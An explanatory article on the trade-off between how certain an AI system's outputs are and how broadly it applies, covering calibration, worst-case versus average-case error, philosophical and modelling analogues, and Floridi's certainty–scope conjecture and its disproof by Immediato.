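# Trade-offs between how certain an AI system's outputs are and how many situations it covers

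## What "certain" and "broad" mean for an AI system

A pocket calculator performs a handful of operations on numbers of limited length, and it gets them right every time. A chatbot such as ChatGPT accepts any question that a person can type, and some of its answers are false. Many researchers suspect that this contrast reflects a general trade-off, in which an AI system can be highly certain or broadly applicable but not both. On this view, designers who want firmer assurance must narrow what the system does. *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, by the Yale philosopher Luciano Floridi (2025), compares the same two machines and expresses the trade-off as an inequality. The idea is older than his paper, and statistics, logic and software engineering each have versions of it.

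The general claim that AI systems trade certainty for breadth is too vague to be true or false. Suppose a vendor tells a hospital that its program for reading X-rays is "99 percent certain". The vendor may mean that the program errs on at most one image in a hundred, or only that it prints "99%" beside each diagnosis. "Works on all X-rays" is also unclear, since it could mean every image the software will accept, or images from every make of scanner.

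### Three senses of certainty

The strongest sense of "certain" is proof that the output is correct for every input the system can receive, including inputs that nobody has tried. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that grew out of an international conference, describes formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a precise requirement) as providing "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". The guarantee depends on those assumptions. A proof about a program, for instance, normally assumes that the hardware running it works.

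A weaker sense of "certain" is a bound on how often the system errs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from aviation as a model for AI, the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Such a bound can come from mathematics or from testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an automated car that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, from which one may conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. If failures are independent and occur at a rate of exactly one per million miles, a car still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. The test therefore supports the bound with only about 63% confidence, and testers who want 95% need about three million miles without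 a failure.

The third sense is the system's stated confidence, a number or phrase it attaches to its output. Stated confidence requires no evidence, so its usefulness depends on calibration, which is how closely it matches how often the system is right. When a calibrated system reports 80% confidence, it succeeds 80% of the time. To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues sort tasks into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of tasks in its bin. A system that reports 90% confidence on each of a hundred tasks and succeeds on seventy has a gap of 0.2.

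Calibration differs from accuracy. If it rains on three days in ten, a program that forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score discrimination separately, measuring whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures.

Philosophers make a similar distinction about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) separates psychological certainty, in which a person is supremely convinced, from epistemic certainty, in which a belief has the highest possible standing as knowledge. Moon's *Certainty* gives the example of Fred, who is certain that all vaccines are dangerous but may have no good evidence for it. A chatbot's stated confidence is comparable to Fred's certainty until somebody checks its calibration. Descartes also described "moral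 certainty", which is enough to live by though possibly false, and a low error rate is similar. These comparisons are loose because the philosophical terms describe beliefs, and an AI system's output need not express a belief.

### Specification: what counts as correct

Proving that a system is correct and measuring its error rate both require a specification, which states the correct output for each input. For a multiplying machine, the specification can be one line stating that, given *a* and *b*, the output must be *a* × *b*.

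Real specifications need more care, even for calculators. Communications of the ACM's *Small-Data Computing* describes how engineers rebuilt the calculator on Android phones. They required that the displayed answer never be off by one or more in the last displayed digit, and they could then reason about whether the program met that requirement. To show π + ⅓ to ten digits, the program works out each number to eleven digits, with an error of at most one unit in the eleventh. Rounding the sum adds at most five more. The total error is at most seven units in the eleventh digit, which is less than one unit in the tenth, so the answer meets the specification. The engineers also found that users disagreed about what some expressions mean, such as whether 50 + 10% is 50.1 or 55. No proof can settle that, and a calculator that provably returns 50.1 is still wrong for a shopkeeper who expected 55.

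Nobody has written a specification for most of what people ask chatbots to do. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that an AI system never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. Making this precise requires formal definitions of harm and causation. Theoretical proposals exist, but neither term is easy to formalise in general. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a specification may differ from what its designers intended. Without a specification, it is unclear what a proof of correctness would prove. Testers can still report an error rate, but they are counting disagreements between the system and whoever marked its answers.

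### Worst case and average case

A worst-case claim is about the single hardest input, while an average-case claim is about inputs that arrive with given probabilities. The two can differ greatly, as one faulty chip shows.

In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor was found to divide some numbers incorrectly because five entries were missing from a lookup table in its division circuit. Gwennap, in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, reported that the chance of an inaccurate result on random pairs of numbers was about one in nine billion. On some pairs, however, the chip failed every time. When it divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and multiplied the result by 3,145,727, it returned 4,195,579 instead of 4,195,835. Floridi uses a worst-case measure, defining certainty as one minus the highest error probability on any input. By that definition the flawed Pentium scores zero, the same as a chip that gets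 every division wrong, even though it was almost perfect on average.

The average also has a weakness, because someone must choose the probabilities. Intel and IBM chose different ones for the same circuit. Intel assumed random numbers and 1,000 divisions a day, and calculated that a spreadsheet user would meet the flaw once in 27,000 years. IBM pointed out that people do not type random numbers. Simple calculations such as 4.1 − 1.1 give, after rounding, a result just under 3, and divisors just under 3 are among those that can trigger the flaw. Using an error chance of one in 100 million and 4.2 million divisions a day, IBM calculated one error every 24 days. Gwennap thought IBM's assumptions about a user's day were ludicrous and Intel's figure was perhaps a bit too long.

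Whether a system counts as correct also depends on the specification. In *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, Edelman (1997) proved that when a flawed Pentium chip divides numbers between 1 and 2, its answer is never off by more than 0.00005. If the specification requires only an error below 0.0001, the chip is provably correct on every input in that range.

In *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, Roughgarden (2020) grants that a good worst-case guarantee saves users from working out which inputs matter to them. He objects that worst-case analysis in effect assumes an adversary who picks the input after seeing the algorithm, which he calls a "rather paranoid" way to think outside security. In *Distributional Analysis*, Roughgarden (2020) warns of the opposite mistake of fitting a solution too closely to one assumed distribution. For chatbots, assuming an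 adversary has some basis. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that people actively try to break the safety measures of AI systems, and rarity does not deter a user who is looking for the worst input.

### Four senses of breadth

Breadth can mean the size of the input domain, which is the number of inputs the system accepts. A calculator that adds two single digits accepts 100 pairs, while a system that reads 100-character messages of lower-case letters and spaces accepts about 10<sup>143</sup> messages. But this number is a poor guide to difficulty. Engineers can prove that a circuit for adding two 64-bit numbers is correct on all of its input pairs, of which there are more than 10<sup>38</sup>. They can do this because one short rule covers every case. Floridi therefore measures the length of the description needed for the inputs and outputs, and calls it scope.

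A second measure is coverage, the share of inputs that the system answers. It matters for systems that can abstain, or decline to answer. An X-ray program that reads 60% of a hospital's images and passes the rest to a radiologist has a coverage of 0.6, however many images it could in principle accept. Predicting with the option to abstain is called selective prediction, and the error rate among the answered inputs is the selective risk. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that write captions for images. Its method scores each caption for confidence and withholds those below a threshold. Each threshold gives one pair of values for coverage and selective risk, and together the pairs form a risk–coverage curve.

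Breadth can also mean the variety of correct outputs. The question "7 × 8?" has one correct answer, but a photograph of a girl walking a dog has no fixed list of correct captions, because the possible sentences are unlimited and, as Sarkar and colleagues note, different captions can match the same image. This variety makes it easier to produce a correct output but harder to specify which outputs are correct. Unlike a calculator, a captioning system can also be judged on whether it can produce most of the good captions or only repeats one safe one.

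The last measure is the range of conditions in which the system is used. The task stays the same while the circumstances change, as when fog obscures the camera's view, dates appear in another format, or an instruction is reworded. Rabanser and colleagues run the same tasks under ordinary and altered conditions, then divide the success rate under altered conditions by the rate under ordinary ones. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also considers how performance changes under paraphrases, tool failures and "mild shifts".

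"Shift" here is short for distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was built or tested on and those it meets in use. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if human drivers grow used to automated cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the cars' safety assessment may no longer hold. The automated car's clean million miles would then have been recorded in traffic unlike what it now meets. They add that powerful AI is likely to create new situations by its own use, so designers should assume shift will occur. An average-case error rate applies only to the distribution it was measured on, and calibration can also fail when the distribution changes. A proof for every input holds however often each input turns up, as long as new inputs lie within the domain it covers and its assumptions remain true.

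A system can be broad by one of these measures and narrow by another. A spam filter accepts any email and sorts every one, but it has only two possible outputs. So whether breadth reduces certainty may depend on which measure one uses. For example, the adding circuit has an enormous input domain and is still proven correct on every input.

### Theorems, regularities and concepts

Once its terms are defined, a version of the trade-off can have one of three kinds of status. It may be a theorem under stated assumptions. For example, computer scientists call some problems NP-hard, which roughly means that a fast method for one of them would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most experts believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. Roughgarden explains that if the conjecture is true, every algorithm for an NP-hard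 problem gives a wrong answer on some inputs or takes impractically long on some. No experiment can overturn that deduction. A critic can only deny the assumption or reply that the bad inputs never come up in practice, which replaces a worst-case claim with an average-case one.

The trade-off may instead be a regularity, meaning a pattern across the systems built and tested so far. Measurements can refute a regularity, and one clear counterexample is enough if the claim is about all systems. Floridi left open whether his inequality would be proved, be refuted or persist as a regularity, but he added in a footnote that he would suspect the last if forced to choose.

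The remaining possibility is a conceptual claim whose quantities nobody can yet measure. In *Epistemic Trade-Off*, Immediato (2025) criticised Floridi's inequality on this ground. Scope is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, and no general method can compute that length. An engineer therefore cannot calculate whether the inequality holds for a working system. Immediato also wrote that the formulation could not be proved or disproved. That was too strong, because a proof about all machines can use a quantity that no one can compute for a particular machine. Within months, Immediato (2025), in *No Universal Hyperbola*, settled definitions that Floridi had left open and then disproved the inequality as written.

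### Fixed limits and movable frontiers

A trade-off may be a limit that no design can pass, or only a limit of present methods. The wording of a claim sometimes shows which is meant. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that "with current models and methods" formal verification cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave, and it calls for more work on the problem. This is a limit of present methods, so it can change. Trade-off curves that researchers measure on existing systems can also change, because they only show what someone has built so far.

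The Android calculator ran into both kinds. Its older versions kept about 16 digits of each number, as most software does. The square root of 1 + 10<sup>−16</sup> − 1 − 10<sup>−16</sup> should be zero, but a standard calculator of that sort rounds the first sum to 1, gets a negative number and reports an error. Such errors looked like an unavoidable result of fast arithmetic. According to Communications of the ACM, the new version avoids them by computing as many digits at each step as the final answer needs, and the extra work hardly matters on a modern phone.

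The new method treats a number as a program that can supply ever more digits. Exact equality is undecidable for such numbers, meaning that no procedure can settle it in every case, however fast the phone. Comparing digits eventually reveals any difference between two numbers, but the comparison never ends if they are equal. The calculator therefore aborts 1 ÷ (π² ÷ π − π), where the divisor is zero, and tells the user it has done so. The engineers could still make such failures rare. The program also keeps an exact fraction whenever it can, which lets it reject 1 ÷ 0 at once, and later versions track rational multiples of π, so sin(π/6) comes out as exactly one half.

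## Philosophical arguments that saying more risks more error

Philosophers compared certainty with breadth long before AI systems existed. They usually discuss a statement or a belief, and breadth here means how much it asserts. "It will rain on Saturday afternoon" asserts more than "It will rain this weekend", so a cautious forecaster would prefer to make the second prediction.

### Content and probability

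The basic argument uses the rule that a conjunction, a claim of the form "A and B", cannot be more probable than either part, because it is true only when both parts are true. Formally, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), which is at most P(A) because P(B given A) is at most 1. If Saturday has a 60% chance of rain, and a wet Saturday is followed by a wet Sunday 70% of the time, the chance of rain on both days is 42%.

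In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), the philosopher of science Karl Popper applied the rule to scientific theories. He wrote that, on given evidence, the probability of a statement decreases as its content increases. Scientists want theories with high content, so he concluded that "a high probability cannot be one of the aims of science". He admired broad theories for being risky, because a theory that rules out more gives experimenters more chances to refute it.

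"Decreases" is slightly too strong. An added claim never raises the probability, but it may leave it unchanged, as when a forecaster adds "and seven is a prime number". The rule also applies only when one statement implies the other. An almanac that lists the sunrise time for every day of next year contains far more claims than a forecast of rain tomorrow, and is far more likely to be entirely right. The words "on given evidence" matter too, because a forecaster who gains a second weather satellite may be able to say more with greater certainty.

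A definition can remove some of these exceptions. According to *An application of information theory to the problem of the scientific experiment*, the theory of information that Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed in 1953 took up Popper's idea that less probable sentences are more informative. If content is one minus probability, the two trade off by definition. But if that probability is the one assigned before any evidence arrives, a statement with high content can still become very probable afterwards, as the almanac does.

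### From one claim to many cases

One can apply the rule to a machine by treating its whole performance as a long conjunction: it is right on the first case, and on the second, and so on. Breadth is then the number of cases, and certainty is the probability that every answer is correct. Suppose a program reads 100 X-rays, with an independent 99% chance of being right on each. Its chance of making no errors is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 1,000 X-rays, the chance is about one in 23,000. To have a 99% chance of making no errors on 100 X-rays, the program would need an error rate of about one in 10,000.

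The program's average error rate stays at about 1% whether it processes a hundred images or a million, and only its chance of making no errors falls. An engineer whose hundred components must all work at once cares about the chance of no errors, while a hospital comparing two programs may care more about the average rate. Floridi appeals to Popper to support his conjecture, but Floridi's own worst-case measure of certainty would stay at 99% in this example no matter how many such images were added.

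The 37% figure also depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose the program errs only when the scanner is faulty, which happens on 1% of days and spoils all of that day's images. Then the chance of a perfect day is still 99%. At the other extreme, the program might misread exactly one image in every batch of 100, with each image equally likely to be misread. It is still 99% reliable on each image, but it never gets a whole batch right. So a program that is 99% reliable on each of 100 cases can have any chance from 0 to 99% of getting them all right.

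By the union bound, the chance of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the separate error chances. If a system's error chance is 1/200 on the first case, 1/400 on the next, and keeps halving, that sum never exceeds 1%. The system could then answer an endless series of cases and still have at least a 99% chance of never being wrong.

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper argued that a universal law has probability zero. He treated the law as infinitely many statements about single instances, each less than certain, and multiplied their probabilities, which assumes that the instances are independent. However, the instances are connected, because the law accounts for all of them if it is true. Similarly, one rule covers all the input pairs of the 64-bit adding circuit. Given the assumptions of the proof that the circuit is correct, it adds each pair correctly with probability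 1, so the probability that it adds all of them correctly is also 1.

The conjunction rule therefore does not show that a broad system must err. That conclusion requires a further argument that some of the system's individual answers are bound to be doubtful.

### Truth, error and information

When saying more brings more risk of error, somebody has to decide how much risk to accept. William James (1897), in *The Will to Believe*, separated two aims, "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!". They conflict because a person who believes more can gain more truths but also risks more errors. James was defending religious faith against critics who would forbid it without sufficient evidence. He replied that these critics were also following a passion, the fear of being wrong, and asked why it was wiser than the hope of being right.

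The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes a modern version in which a true belief scores R and a false belief scores −W, where R and W are both positive. Suspending judgement can score zero. Believing a claim with probability *p* then has an expected score of *p*R − (1 − *p*)W, which is above zero when *p* is greater than W/(R + W). Someone who counts an error as being as bad as a truth is good should therefore believe anything more likely than not, while someone who counts it as nine times as bad should believe only claims that are more than 90% likely. An AI system that abstains when its confidence is low likewise avoids errors but gives up some truths.

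This scoring treats all truths alike, so "It will rain somewhere this year" earns as much as an exact forecast. Isaac Levi, an American philosopher, changed that in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). *The value of truth and the value of information* (2006) identifies those two values as the basic ones in his theory of inquiry. Levi begins with a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. The inquirer may pick one, or may say only that the truth lies somewhere in a larger group. In a simple form, his rule is to choose the response A with the highest value of

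P(A) + *q* × C(A)

Here P(A) is the probability that A is true, and C(A) is A's informational value, which in the simplest case is the share of possible answers that A rules out. The index of boldness, *q*, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight information gets. A true response scores 1 + *q* × C(A) and a false one scores *q* × C(A), so keeping *q* at or below 1 ensures that no false response scores higher than a true one.

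Suppose a birdwatcher glimpses a bird that must be a sparrow, a finch, a bunting or a lark, with probabilities of 60%, 22%, 12% and 6%.

| Response | Probability | Share ruled out | Score at *q* = 0.2 | Score at *q* = 0.6 | Score at *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.05 | **1.35** |
| Sparrow or finch | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.92 | **1.12** | 1.32 |
| Sparrow, finch or bunting | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.19 |
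| Any of the four | 1.00 | 0 | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A timid birdwatcher (*q* = 0.2) commits to nothing, a bolder one says "sparrow or finch", and the boldest names the sparrow. If a clear photograph raises the sparrow's probability to 99%, even the timid birdwatcher should name it, since that response scores 1.14. The better evidence has made the most informative answer safe. Levi's rule is advice about how to answer, so observations of what people do cannot refute it. The inquirer still has to choose *q* and decide which answers belong on the list.

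### How much people choose to say

Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, tested whether people make this kind of exchange. In three studies, participants ranked estimates of uncertain quantities by preference. One quantity was the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987. Participants saw the estimates "140–150" and "50–300" and learned that the true number was 159. Ninety percent preferred "140–150", although only the wider range contained the true number.

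Yaniv and Foster explained such rankings with a model that adds a penalty for inaccuracy to a penalty for width. They measured inaccuracy as the distance from the middle of the range to the truth, divided by the width of the range. By this measure "140–150" misses by 1.4 widths and "50–300" by only 0.06, so the participants gave up a good deal of accuracy for information. However, the middle of the narrow range, 145, is also slightly closer to the true value, 159, than the middle of the wide one, 175, so some participants may have been choosing the range with the closer midpoint.

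In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), Yaniv and Foster gave 44 University of Chicago students 42 general-knowledge questions and let them choose how precisely to answer. For the date of the first transatlantic flight, for example, a student could mark a century, a decade or a single year. Yaniv and Foster calculated that the students would have been right 5% of the time if they had always put their best guess on the finest scale. On successively coarser scales, they would have been right 13%, 24%, 43% and 67% of the time, and 100% on the coarsest, which covered the whole range. The students' knowledge is the same in all six figures, so the differences show how much accuracy falls as answers become more precise.

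The students varied the scale of their answers. For all but the coarsest scale, hit rates ranged from 37% to 56% and did not rise steadily as the scales got coarser. The students evidently gave vaguer answers where they knew less.

Yaniv and Foster asked another 43 people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the truth, but only 43% of the ranges did. To reach 95%, the typical participant would have needed ranges 17 times wider. Yaniv and Foster suggest that people use the width of a range to signal roughly how large an error to expect, not as a near-guarantee. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author likewise argue that it is too quick to blame such narrow ranges on overconfidence, since a good guess has to be informative as well as accurate. This may excuse the speaker, but the stated confidence is still badly calibrated, and a listener who takes "95%" literally will be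 misled.

The conflict also depends on how much the speaker knows. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) proposed that people want an answer to be both informative enough and likely enough to be correct. People with moderate or good knowledge can find a level of detail that meets both requirements, but people with poor knowledge cannot. In that case, participants often gave informative answers that they were less confident in than their own standard required. When "don't know" was available, they could use it to avoid the conflict.

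### Generality, realism and precision in models

Biologists have argued over a related trade-off in scientific models. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) wrote that biologists would like models to be as general, realistic and precise as possible, "but this cannot be done". A faithful model of an ecosystem might need a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Computers of the time could not solve the equations, and people could not have made sense of a solution, so biologists had to simplify.

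Levins described three strategies, each of which gives up one of three goals, generality, realism or precision. Fishery biologists gave up generality, measuring a few quantities accurately to make testable predictions about a particular population. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism, writing general equations that ignored things like time lags, much as a physicist ignores friction. Levins preferred to give up precision. His models predicted only that one quantity would be greater than another, for example in a comparison of tropical and temperate species. Generality is close to breadth here, but precision and realism are not the same as certainty, since a vague model can be more certain to be right than a precise one.

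Levins did not define his terms. Plutynski (2006), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, quotes definitions that Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober gave in 1993. A model is more general if it applies to more real systems, more realistic if it includes more variables known to have an effect, and precise if it yields exact predictions. Orzack and Sober then gave a counterexample. In the simplest model of population growth, a population of size N grows at the rate *r*N. A richer model subtracts a term for crowding, *b*N². Setting *b* to zero gives back the simple model, so the richer model fits every population that the simple one fits and is therefore at least as general, while also being more realistic.

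Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that he had never denied that a model could improve in several ways at once, as a bad model easily can. He pictured all available models as points on a graph, with generality along one axis and realism along the other. A poor model lies well inside the region these points fill and can gain on both axes, but a model on the outer boundary can gain on one only by losing on the other. He gave the growth equation *r*N as an example. It is unrealistic as a general account, but bacteriologists use it successfully by applying it only to the phase when bacteria multiply unhindered.

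Levins admitted that there would be no trade-off if the region were a rectangle, because the model at its top right corner would be best on both counts. He thought that anyone who believed population biology was like this had to prove it. But he held that a model's realism depends on the question being asked, which makes it impossible to rank models by realism alone. Without such a ranking, nobody can plot the region's boundary and check its shape.

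The dispute continued over what sort of claim Levins had made. Odenbaugh defends it as a practical claim about scientists with limited abilities, which formal counterexamples do not refute. Hasnes-Beninson (2024), in *A strategy to what end?*, similarly takes it to mean that a model that maximised all three goals would be unmanageable, though not impossible. Orzack, in *What, If Anything, Is "The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology?"*, maintains that the claim is neither true nor a sound guide to practice. If the limit is practical, it can change, and faster computers have already weakened Levins's complaint about unsolvable equations, though not his complaint about solutions that nobody can understand.

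*The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building*, by John Matthewson and Michael Weisberg (2009), made the disagreement easier to state by defining three kinds of trade-off. In a strict trade-off, any gain in one quality brings a loss in the other. In an increase trade-off, one quality can rise while the other stays the same, but both cannot rise together. In what they call a Levins trade-off, both can rise for a while, but they cannot both be at their maximum.

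Popper's rule describes an increase trade-off. On fixed evidence, adding claims to a statement cannot make it more probable, but may leave its probability unchanged. The popular claim that no AI system can be both highly certain and broadly applicable is closer to a Levins trade-off, but the conjunction rule does not establish it. Circuits that add single digits and circuits that add 64-bit numbers can both reach the maximum probability of 1, so the boundary is flat over that range, as in Levins's rectangle.

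## Floridi's certainty–scope conjecture and its disproof

Floridi's conjecture is an attempt to explain why a broad system must get some of its answers wrong, something the conjunction rule does not explain. He published it in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2025 and invited readers to prove or refute it. He wrote that a proof would establish a law-like constraint on what AI can do.

### The inequality

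The conjecture treats an AI system as a mechanism M that turns each input from a set I into an output from a set O. Spec(*x*) stands for the correct output for input *x*. Certainty is then

C(M) = 1 − (the highest probability, over all inputs *x* in I, that M's output differs from Spec(*x*))

This is a worst-case bound on the error rate. A translation program that errs once in a hundred tries on most sentences, but nine times in ten on one particular idiom, has a certainty of 0.1. Scope is

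S(M) = K(I) + K(O)

where K is Kolmogorov complexity, a length in bits. The conjecture is that some constant *k* between 0 and 1, the same for all mechanisms, satisfies

C(M) × S(M) ≤ *k*

for every "sufficiently expressive" M. Floridi drew two corollaries. A perfectly certain mechanism has a scope of at most *k*, and a mechanism with a scope above *k* has a certainty below 1. On a graph of certainty against scope, the equation C × S = *k* traces a hyperbola, and the conjecture puts every mechanism on or below that curve.

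Floridi's first version was 1 − C(M) × S(M) ≥ *k*. Alberto Messina showed him that it contained mistakes, and Floridi published a correction in the same journal. The first version rearranges to C × S ≤ 1 − *k*, which is the same claim with a new name for the constant if *k* lies between 0 and 1. With brackets around 1 − C, it would instead mean that error multiplied by scope can never fall below *k*. No mechanism could then be perfect, however narrow, because a perfect one has an error of zero.

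The corrected inequality is much stricter than the everyday idea of a trade-off. If the shortest program that describes a mechanism's inputs and outputs is 1,000 bits long (about 125 characters of text), the inequality requires the mechanism to get its hardest input right less than once in a thousand tries.

Programs that always give the same output for the same input can only have a certainty of 0 or 1. If such a program makes even one mistake, as the flawed Pentium did, its certainty is 0, so C × S is also 0 and the program satisfies the inequality whatever its scope. Among these programs, only those that make no mistakes could be counterexamples to the conjecture.

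### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million-letter string that just repeats "ab" has a very low complexity, because a program of a few words can print it. If the million letters are instead drawn at random, the complexity is almost certainly not much less than the roughly 4.7 million bits needed to store the string.

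Most strings are like the second one. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2<sup>*n*−9</sup> programs that are at least ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 500 can have a program that short. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, but changing the language alters it by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for the other. To apply the measure to a set, one first writes the set as a string in an agreed code.

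No general method can compute K. If one could, a program much shorter than a million bits could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This is a contradiction, because no program of a million bits or fewer can print that string.

In *Epistemic Trade-Off*, Immediato considers this problem most serious in safety-critical industries, where engineers need measures they can audit. Compression software gives a rough estimate of K, but he considers such estimates heuristic and dependent on context. They also give only an upper bound on K, because a program much shorter than the compressed file might print the same string.

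Immediato also objected that Floridi's formula is static, while certainty and scope change over time and also depend on the people who supervise the machine and on its setting. An X-ray program, for example, may cause fewer errors when a radiologist reviews its doubtful cases, and more after the hospital buys an unfamiliar scanner. He called for models with separate terms for the limits of the algorithm, the influence of human oversight, and friction in the surrounding system.

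Floridi could accept this point and keep the inequality by letting M stand for the program and the radiologist together.

### The analogy with logic

Floridi links his conjecture to older results, including the no-free-lunch theorems and PAC bounds of learning theory. Another comes from the computer scientists Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman, who studied programs that store facts as sentences and work out what follows from them. *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Levesque and Brachman, 1985) describes how correct reasoning becomes harder as the language for stating the facts becomes more expressive. Breadth here means the range of facts the language can state.

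One of their examples is a university database that lists each course and its department. A program can find how many courses the computer science department offers just by counting rows. Now suppose someone also knows that at least one of csc148 and csc149 is a computer science course. No row can hold that fact, and a program that uses it must reason case by case. They observe that an expressive language is useful mainly because it lets people leave out what they do not know. In full first-order logic, which has words for "every" and "some", no procedure can decide in every case whether one sentence follows from others. Without those words, a procedure exists, but none is fast in every case unless P = NP.

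The computing time needed can jump suddenly as a language becomes more expressive. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, compared two small languages for describing types of things. Both can express "a person all of whose children are doctors", but only the larger one can express "a person all of whose rich children are doctors". The task is to decide whether one description covers everything that another covers. For the smaller language, they found a method whose running time grows with the square of the descriptions' length. For the larger one, they proved that no method is fast in every case unless P = NP. Their proof translates sentences of propositional logic into descriptions, so that one sentence implies another exactly when the second's description covers the first's. A fast method for comparing descriptions would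 therefore also check logical implication quickly.

Other additions to the smaller language left the task tractable. Brachman and Levesque added a way to state minimum numbers and a way to chain relations together, which makes it possible to describe "a person with at least two grandchildren". The result surprised them, because these additions had seemed at least as likely to make the task intractable as the one that did.

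This work gives Floridi's inequality little support, because it holds correctness fixed. A program for the larger language can be right on every input if it has enough time, and Floridi's C has no term for time. Deadlines, however, create a related trade-off. Levesque and Brachman consider having a program answer "unknown" if it hasn't finished after a set time. They think this is much less serious than answering "yes" when the truth is "no". The program then abstains on hard questions, so its coverage falls while its remaining answers stay correct. They still call this a "pseudo-solution", because it becomes very hard to specify which answer the program will give.

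Their results also concern the worst case. They grant that a program may work well on a wide range of questions, but they would not rely on this for a robot that needs to know whether it is raining before acting. They write that nobody seems able to say what an average question would be like.

### Two ways to break the bound

Floridi had not defined "sufficiently expressive", so Immediato considered all mechanisms that have finite, non-empty sets of inputs and outputs and give an output for every input. Floridi also had not said which of two standard versions of K he meant, so Immediato disproved the conjecture for both.

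In prefix complexity, no valid program may be the beginning of another. A program of zero bits is the beginning of every program, so if it were valid, it would be the only one. Every valid program therefore has at least one bit, so K(I) and K(O) are each at least 1, and S(M) is at least 2.

The conjecture requires the scope S to be no greater than *k*/C, where C is the certainty. When C is at least one half, *k*/C is at most 2*k*, which is less than 2 because *k* is less than 1. But S is at least 2, so any mechanism that gets its hardest input right at least half the time breaks the bound. One example is a calculator that adds two single digits, the kind of machine Floridi uses to illustrate high certainty. Its certainty is 1 and its scope is at least 2, so their product is at least 2, which is greater than *k*.

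Immediato notes that the inequality is ambiguous because S is in bits while *k* is a pure number. He adds that his proof does not depend on any particular scaling of S, but this first argument, from prefix complexity, does. Two bits are a quarter of a byte, so if S were in bytes, a perfect mechanism with the minimum scope would score 0.25 and could satisfy the bound.

His second argument, which uses plain complexity, does not have this weakness. Plain complexity allows any string of bits to be a program. For any number T, fewer than 2<sup>T+1</sup> strings have a complexity of T bits or less, because there are fewer than 2<sup>T+1</sup> programs that short. But infinitely many finite sets could serve as O, so some of them must have a complexity above T. Immediato picks one of these, along with any finite set of inputs and any specification that assigns an output to each input. He then takes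 a mechanism that matches the specification exactly. Since there are finitely many inputs, this can be a lookup table that lists the correct output for each one.

The table makes no errors, so its certainty C is 1, and its scope is greater than T. If T is a million, the product of certainty and scope is more than a million. If scope is measured in bytes or gigabytes, choosing a larger T gives the same result. The same reasoning works for prefix complexity, which also allows only finitely many programs up to any given length.

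Immediato also shows that his disproof holds under any definition of certainty that gives a score of 1 to a mechanism that is right on every input. This includes an average-case measure.

The proof allows I to contain a single input, in which case the table gives only one output. O can still be a huge random collection of outputs that the table never produces, and Floridi's formula counts them all as scope. A supporter of the trade-off could fairly object that such a table is not broad. However, this is a fault in the definition of scope, and a table with a different output for each of a million inputs also violates the bound.

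Floridi had said that an outright refutation would be the most startling possible outcome and would show that current approaches to AI had not exhausted what is possible. The refutation needed only a lookup table, so the inequality was false for machines that already existed, and disproving it revealed no new ability in AI systems.

### What scope and certainty leave out

A program that prints every string of up to a million characters could be only a few hundred bits long, though it would take unimaginably long to run. These strings include almost anything a person might type to a chatbot, yet as a set of inputs they add only those few hundred bits to the chatbot's scope.

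Suppose a second machine accepts only 1,000 messages, each made of 100 randomly chosen lower-case letters and spaces. No pattern shortens the list, so its complexity is about 467,000 bits. By Floridi's measure, this machine has far more scope than the one that accepts nearly everything. Scope can also rise when a system accepts fewer inputs. If an engineer blocks a random half of the million-character strings, the description of the inputs gets longer because it must record which half.

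Floridi wanted to measure how much open-ended complexity a system can handle, and he expected generative AI to score highly. But Kolmogorov complexity (K) measures how irregular a set is, which is different from how large or varied it is. Generative AI scores low on this measure because "any text in, any text out" is a short description.

Certainty is also hard to apply to generative AI, because Spec assigns one correct output to each input. If a user asks for a sonnet about the sea, no single sonnet is the correct answer. If one were designated correct, every other sonnet would count as an error, so even a great poet would have a certainty close to zero.

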